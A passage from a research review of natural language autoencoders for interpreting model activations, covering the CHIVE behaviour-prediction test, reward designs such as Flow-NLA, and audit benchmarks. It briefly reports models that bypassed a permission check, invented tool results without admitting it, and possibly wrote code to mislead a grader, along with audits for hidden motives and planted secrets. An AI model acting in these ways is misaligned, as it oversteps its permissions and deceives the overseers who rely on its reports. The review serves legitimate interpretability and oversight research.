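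The same researchers ran a similar test on wrong answers. Claude Opus 4.7 saw only the problem and the wrong answer, and it still guessed the confusion with Carmichael numbers that Gemma's explanation had seemed to reveal. For each wrong answer, Opus guessed the cause once with the explanation and once without. All three judges considered the two guesses definitely the same in 61% of cases.

### Predicting behaviour beyond the transcript

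Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built CHIVE, a much larger test of behaviour. It starts with ordinary prompts, many from real conversations, and samples 30 responses to each. An investigator model looks for unexpected behaviour, edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing this function:

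randomNum(max, min) = floor(random() × max) + min

When its parameters "max" and "min" are set to 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses, typically 2 to 9. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 responses. Gemma had apparently based its answers on the parameter names rather than the arithmetic.

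Each experiment becomes a claim that a particular edit would change the behaviour. A claim is labelled true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change was at most 15 points. The false claims are plausible, because the investigator thought them worth testing. The labels depend on measured frequencies, so they hold even if the investigator's account of the behaviour is wrong.

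Claude Opus 4.8 then read each transcript and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder (SAE). None of the three tools made its estimates more accurate than reading the transcript alone, for either of two target models. The result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as readers, and after Claude Fable 5 optimised the prompts and settings for each tool overnight.

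The tools did change the readers' answers. On the function above, Karvonen and colleagues report that the NLA described the model as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which pointed towards the parameter names. But in other cases the tools misled the reader, and these cancelled out the successes. The outputs usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, which the reader could already see. For only 0.6% of the true claims, a judge found an explicit statement in the NLA's output that the feature caused the behaviour.

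This seems to conflict with the audits in which NLAs helped expose a hidden motive. The results probably differ because the cause lies in different places. Narrow fine-tuning puts something into the model that the prompt doesn't contain, so an auditor can look for concepts that appear in the explanation but not in the text. In CHIVE, the cause is a detail of the prompt, and the reader has to work out which one matters.

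The test has limits. The readers couldn't alter the target model's activations, since that would come close to running the experiment. Some outcomes may be impossible to predict without running it. Most of the behaviours were also fairly simple, and a model that writes code to fool a grader might represent its purpose more distinctly than one that misreads a parameter name. Still, researchers have little reason to trust a tool on answers they can't check if it adds nothing on answers they can.

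Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict the effects of edits on their own behaviour. Training improved the predictions substantially, but only to about the level of Opus reading the same transcript. When Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were each trained on data about the other, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, so there was no sign of privileged access. Mayne and colleagues had found the opposite: a model's own explanations predicted its behaviour better than explanations from other models that had given the same answer. Both findings can hold if a model's explanations reflect habits that another model can learn from enough examples, since only the other models in CHIVE received such examples.

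Karvonen and colleagues applied the baseline to four case studies from the original NLA paper, including the model that answered in Russian and the one that ignored its calculator. Given only a description of each behaviour, Opus could guess the cause that the researchers had found with the NLA. Most case studies in Anthropic's system cards don't include such a comparison, so readers can't tell how much of the evidence came from the tool.

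Many of those case studies concern what a model believed, for example that bypassing a permission check was legitimate. That belief is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the check had it believed this was forbidden. Researchers could test that by clearly stating the prohibition in the prompt and running the model again, although it is hard to edit the prompt so that only the model's belief about the bypass changes.

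## Can the training reward make false statements costly?

The standard reward for a natural language autoencoder (NLA) depends only on reconstruction error, so the verbalizer is not penalized for a false statement unless that statement makes the reconstruction worse. Dingeto responded by training the target model instead, while other researchers changed the reward. Some made it sensitive to more of the information in an explanation. Others had a judge check the explanation's claims against the text, which is a more flexible version of the name-matching reward.

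### Measuring usefulness, support and writing separately

Lek and colleagues trained NLAs with the standard reward for three open models: Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. They used a language model as a judge in three tests of what changes as reconstruction improves.

- **Usefulness:** the judge reads only the explanation and answers questions about the source text, such as its topic or tense. It also picks the text's true continuation from ten candidates and predicts whether the target model answered a user, refused or asked for clarification.
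- **Support:** the judge reads the source text and the explanation, splits the explanation into claims, and marks each one as supported, contradicted or unsupported.
- **Writing:** the judge reads only the explanation and counts passages that are unclear, contradictory or repetitive.

One text gave the real name of someone called Jonn Hart as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's explanation gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. It failed the support test because the names were wrong, and it failed the writing test because they contradicted one another. But a reader would still learn that the text was about someone's real name, and two of the invented surnames look a little like the true one.

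Anthropic's four released NLAs showed the same combination. Given their explanations, the judge picked the true continuation 97% to 99% of the time, but 76% to 93% of the claims it checked were unsupported or contradicted.

In the new training runs, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) rose together with an index that averages unsupported claims and writing defects. The correlations were 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. Each correlation compares points within a single training run, so it doesn't show that better reconstruction caused the false claims.

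The explanations also became more informative over the same period. To check that they gave the judge more than the general topic, Lek and colleagues paired similar texts and wrote a question that the two texts in each pair answer differently. For example, "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" give different answers to "Who lent the book?" They then compared the probability the judge gave the correct answer when it saw the right explanation with the probability when it saw the other text's explanation. The average log ratio rose from 0.6 to 1.1 after the warm start to between 1.2 and 2.4.

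Each question has two possible answers, one for each text, so this average is also the log odds that an explanation leads the judge to the right answer for its own text. A value of 1.2 means odds of about 3 to 1, and 2.4 means odds of 11 to 1. These odds look much better than Denamganaï's lineup results, but his false accounts differed from the true one in only one or two claims, while these pairs were separate texts and some of the questions were about grammar or opinion.

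### What the reconstruction error can't reward

Lek and colleagues also showed that the standard reward ignores some true information, even with a perfect reconstructor. An explanation usually fits several possible activations, but the reconstructor has to give a single answer. Let *H* be an activation that fits the explanation and *u* the reconstruction, both with length 1. Then

average of ‖H − u‖² = 2 − 2 u·μ

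where *μ* is the average of the activations that fit. The best *u* points in the same direction as *μ*, which makes *u·μ* equal to the length of *μ*. The lowest possible error is therefore

2 − 2‖μ‖

The reward depends only on the average of the possible activations, so an explanation that rules out some of them without changing that average does not increase the reward.

In Lek and colleagues' example, an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The explanation "horizontal" rules out up and down, but right and left are opposites, so their average is still zero. If the reconstructor guesses "right", its error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of 2, which is the same as the average error without any explanation.

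The table adds three other explanations for comparison. In the last row, the verbalizer always identifies the correct axis but gets the direction right only 60% of the time.

| Explanation | Possible directions | Lowest average error | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All four | 2 | 0 bits |
| "Horizontal" | Right or left | 2 | 1 bit |
| "Right or up" | Right or up | 0.59 | 1 bit |
| "Right", always correct | Right | 0 | 2 bits |
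| "Right", correct 60% of the time | Right (60%) or left (40%) | 1.6 | 1.03 bits |

"Horizontal" is always true, while the unreliable "right" is false 40% of the time and is barely more informative. But under the standard reward, "horizontal" earns nothing and the guess scores higher. Suppose that loving and hating a film produced opposite activations. A verbalizer that couldn't tell which applied would score higher by guessing "loves it" than by writing "has a strong opinion". Real activations are unlikely to cancel this neatly, so we can't infer from this example how often the problem occurs in practice.

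### Rewarding explanations that help remove noise

Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation. If *h* is the activation, rescaled for training, and *ε* is random noise, the noisy copy is

x = a h + b ε, with a² + b² = 1

The reconstructor estimates the noise added to the activation, and the verbalizer earns a higher reward when its explanation makes that estimate more accurate. The reward combines the errors over a range of noise levels. With almost no noise, the reconstructor can see the activation, so the explanation hardly matters. The task becomes ordinary reconstruction when the input is almost all noise. Most of the useful signal comes from the levels in between.

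In the example with four directions, suppose the true activation is (1, 0), or "right", and noise has moved it to (0.55, 0.5), after correcting for the scaling. Right and up now seem about equally likely. With a typical noise of 0.6 in each coordinate, the best estimate without an explanation is about (0.48, 0.41), which has a squared error of 0.44. The explanation "horizontal" rules out up, so the estimate moves to (0.91, 0) and the error falls to 0.01. With an ideal reconstructor, the total benefit over all noise levels is about one bit, which is the information in the word "horizontal".

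Under this reward, the unreliable "right" would earn only about 3% more than "horizontal". This may be one reason Flow-NLA produced fewer false claims, although Lek and colleagues didn't test that directly.

| Target model | Reward | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Writing defects per explanation | Accuracy on questions about the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 83.7% | 1.63 | 79.7% |
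| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 0.99 | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Standard | 77.8% | 1.38 | 84.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 0.89 | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Standard | 81.3% | 1.50 | 77.5% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 0.75 | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA was about as useful as the standard method, though slightly worse at predicting the behaviour of Qwen and Apertus. Its share of unsupported claims stayed near or below the level after the warm start, but was still well over half. So it mostly prevented reinforcement learning from adding false claims and did much less to remove those already there.

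The new reward may not account for all of the improvement. Flow-NLA also scored explanations with a running average of recent reconstructors, while the standard method used the latest one. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that differences in their set-up limit what they can attribute to the reward alone.

They also acknowledge that Flow-NLA can still reward unsupported wording, because the explanation only has to help predict the activation. Denamganaï's relabelling argument applies too. Lek and colleagues considered using the source text to correct false claims, but expected this to push explanations away from what can be read from the activation alone.

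### Tests with answers from experiments

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Marco Bazzani and Dan Mossing did use the source text. They first built tests that resemble parts of an audit, all on Qwen3-8B. One test covered knowledge that the model doesn't report, such as a blogger's age group. For this test, they removed any document that stated or directly implied the answer.

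To test whether a mark beside a wrong option caused a mistake, the researchers asked the model each question five times with the mark and five times without it, and dropped questions it didn't answer consistently. This left 438 mistakes that the mark caused and 438 that the model made even without it, matched for difficulty.

In the fabrication test, the model had to look up a fact or check a status, but the tool it needed was broken. The researchers kept the cases where it invented a result without admitting it. A judge checked the explanations for signs that the model knew the result was false, such as the phrase "mock license records". The judge flagged only about 1% of transcripts without a fabrication. However, scores varied so much between training runs that the researchers didn't use this test to compare NLAs.

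The researchers then gave the verbalizer more input. The standard NLA receives one activation from layer 24, but some secret words were easier to recover from earlier layers. The new verbalizer received the activations from 28 layers at the same token, plus a weighted average of the layer-24 activations at all earlier tokens. A small network trained alongside the verbalizer set the weights. Using several layers made the NLA better at detecting concepts that the researchers had added to an early layer, and the information from earlier tokens helped it date books.

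The reconstructor still rebuilt only the layer-24 activation. The verbalizer had access to information from other layers, but it was rewarded for reporting that information only if it helped reconstruct layer 24. Having the reconstructor rebuild activations from five layers instead of one brought no clear benefit.

### Rewarding true claims

For the last 50 training steps, Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for accuracy. Claude Opus 4.8 read the source text, four sampled continuations of it and a group of explanations, and gave each explanation a score *s* from 1 to 9. Specific, correct claims raised the score, false claims lowered it, and vague ones earned almost nothing. The reward became

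negative reconstruction error + 0.0213 × (s − 5)/4

A score of 7 therefore adds about 0.021 more to an explanation's reward than a score of 3, so the higher-scoring explanation can receive more total reward even if its reconstruction error is up to 0.021 higher. The researchers chose this weight so that accuracy accounted for about half of the variation in reward. Claims about the text became more accurate.

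An earlier attempt penalised false claims throughout training, and the explanations became vague. One text announced an event for Korean-language students, with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The standard NLA placed the event at both UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The NLA penalised throughout training avoided this mistake by describing only an "academic event or presentation announcement", probably in a university setting.

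The example of the Korean kings shows why this happens. There, guessing a name that was right one time in ten lowered the average error by 0.002 compared with writing "a Korean king". Now suppose a judge adds *w* to the reward for a true name and subtracts *w* for a false one. Naming a king changes the average reward by

0.002 + w(0.1 − 0.9) = 0.002 − 0.8w

This is negative for any *w* above 0.0025, so even a small penalty makes the vague description the better choice. If the verbalizer can't read the name from the activation, "a Korean king" is also the more honest description. But a penalty early in training may stop the verbalizer from trying names before it has learned which ones it can read. The brief final phase largely avoided this, and the explanations' vagueness score rose only from 3.2 to 3.6.

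Rewards for truth have similar side effects elsewhere. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examined methods for making language models' ordinary answers more accurate. One reward rose when a model padded its answers with true but irrelevant claims, and another favoured short answers.

In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) trained a model to recover the source text from an activation, using a reward based partly on matching names and numbers. A separate model then answered questions from the recovered text. On summaries of patient notes, this system invented the patient's name 10% of the time, compared with 87% to 99% for methods that answered directly from the activation. But the reward doesn't explain the difference, because the system invented names only 6% of the time before that stage of training. It gave the correct name only 3% of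 the time. On the main test set, the share of highly repetitive outputs rose from under 1% to 28%.

### Auditing scores that fall as reconstruction improves

Bazzani and Mossing tracked their tests over 500 training steps, averaging 12 runs across four versions of the NLA. Every score rose sharply in the first 100 steps. After that, some kept rising and others levelled off or fell, although reconstruction kept improving. They suggest three reasons why an explanation might lack useful information.

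| Possible reason | Scores that fit it | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| The activation doesn't contain the information | Influence of a hint, blogger's age: flat after 100 steps | A different activation or method |
| The activation contains it, but reporting it earns too little | Mathematical technique, date of a book: falling after 100 steps | A different reward |
| Reporting it earns a reward, but the verbalizer hasn't learned how | Secret words, added concepts: rising for most of training | More or better training |

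The evidence is fairly strong where scores fell, because earlier explanations had contained more of this information, so the verbalizer could read it from the activations. The flat scores are harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.8 also found a blogger's age harder to infer from the text than a book's period or a writer's native language, which suggests that there may be little information about age to find. But Denamganaï's probes suggest that the activations do contain information about a hint's influence.

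Stopping training early would avoid some of the losses. In Lek and colleagues' tests with paired texts, the gain in useful information also levelled off after about 200 steps. But an auditor who stopped there would miss later improvements in finding secret words, a task closer to what an audit is for.

### Claims about the model's thinking

A judge that sees only the text can't check a statement such as "the model is trying to avoid detection". Lek and colleagues exclude claims about hidden computation from their measure of support. Bazzani and Mossing tell the judge that claims about the model's inner state "earn nothing and cost nothing".

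The verbalizer can therefore easily improve its score by replacing a false claim about the text with an unfounded claim about the model's thoughts. The judge's instructions limit this by giving the lowest scores to explanations that are mostly uncheckable, but one or two uncheckable claims among several accurate ones would not lower the score. Those claims might also become more convincing, since a reader who finds that the names and quotations are correct has more reason to believe what the same explanation says about the model's motive.

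The sampled continuations let the judge check some claims about what the model predicts. With the carrot couplet, a judge that saw several continuations ending in "rabbit" could mark a claim about the planned rhyme as correct. But continuations can't distinguish between two causes that produce the same words. The line "No_macro_used=True" in Claude Mythos Preview's code would look the same whether the model meant to mislead a grader or was mistaken about its own code.

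Checking explanations against the text can also discourage true reports about the model's state. After the final phase of training, the verbalizer was less likely to mention concepts that had been artificially added to the activations. The researchers added these concepts only during testing, so the final phase didn't penalise these reports directly. The verbalizer had probably learned to stay close to the text in general. This tendency didn't suppress everything absent from the text, since the verbalizer's ability to find secret words didn't clearly suffer.

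A better reward for claims about thinking would need answers from outside the text. Experiments can supply some of them, such as whether removing a hint changes the model's response. Researchers can also plant the answers themselves, as Blasi Núñez and colleagues did when they gave their NLA a bonus for naming secret words. The NLA got better at naming secrets in models it had not trained on.

Šekrst and Geld point out that this approach is limited because the only known answers about hidden goals and strategic deception are those that researchers have planted in test models. For a model in ordinary use, there is no known answer to compare an explanation with. A reward based on planted cases would therefore help only if the verbalizer's accuracy carried over to unplanted ones. Researchers could begin to test this by rewarding correct accounts of one kind of influence, such as hints, and then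 measuring accuracy on another, such as fabricated results.
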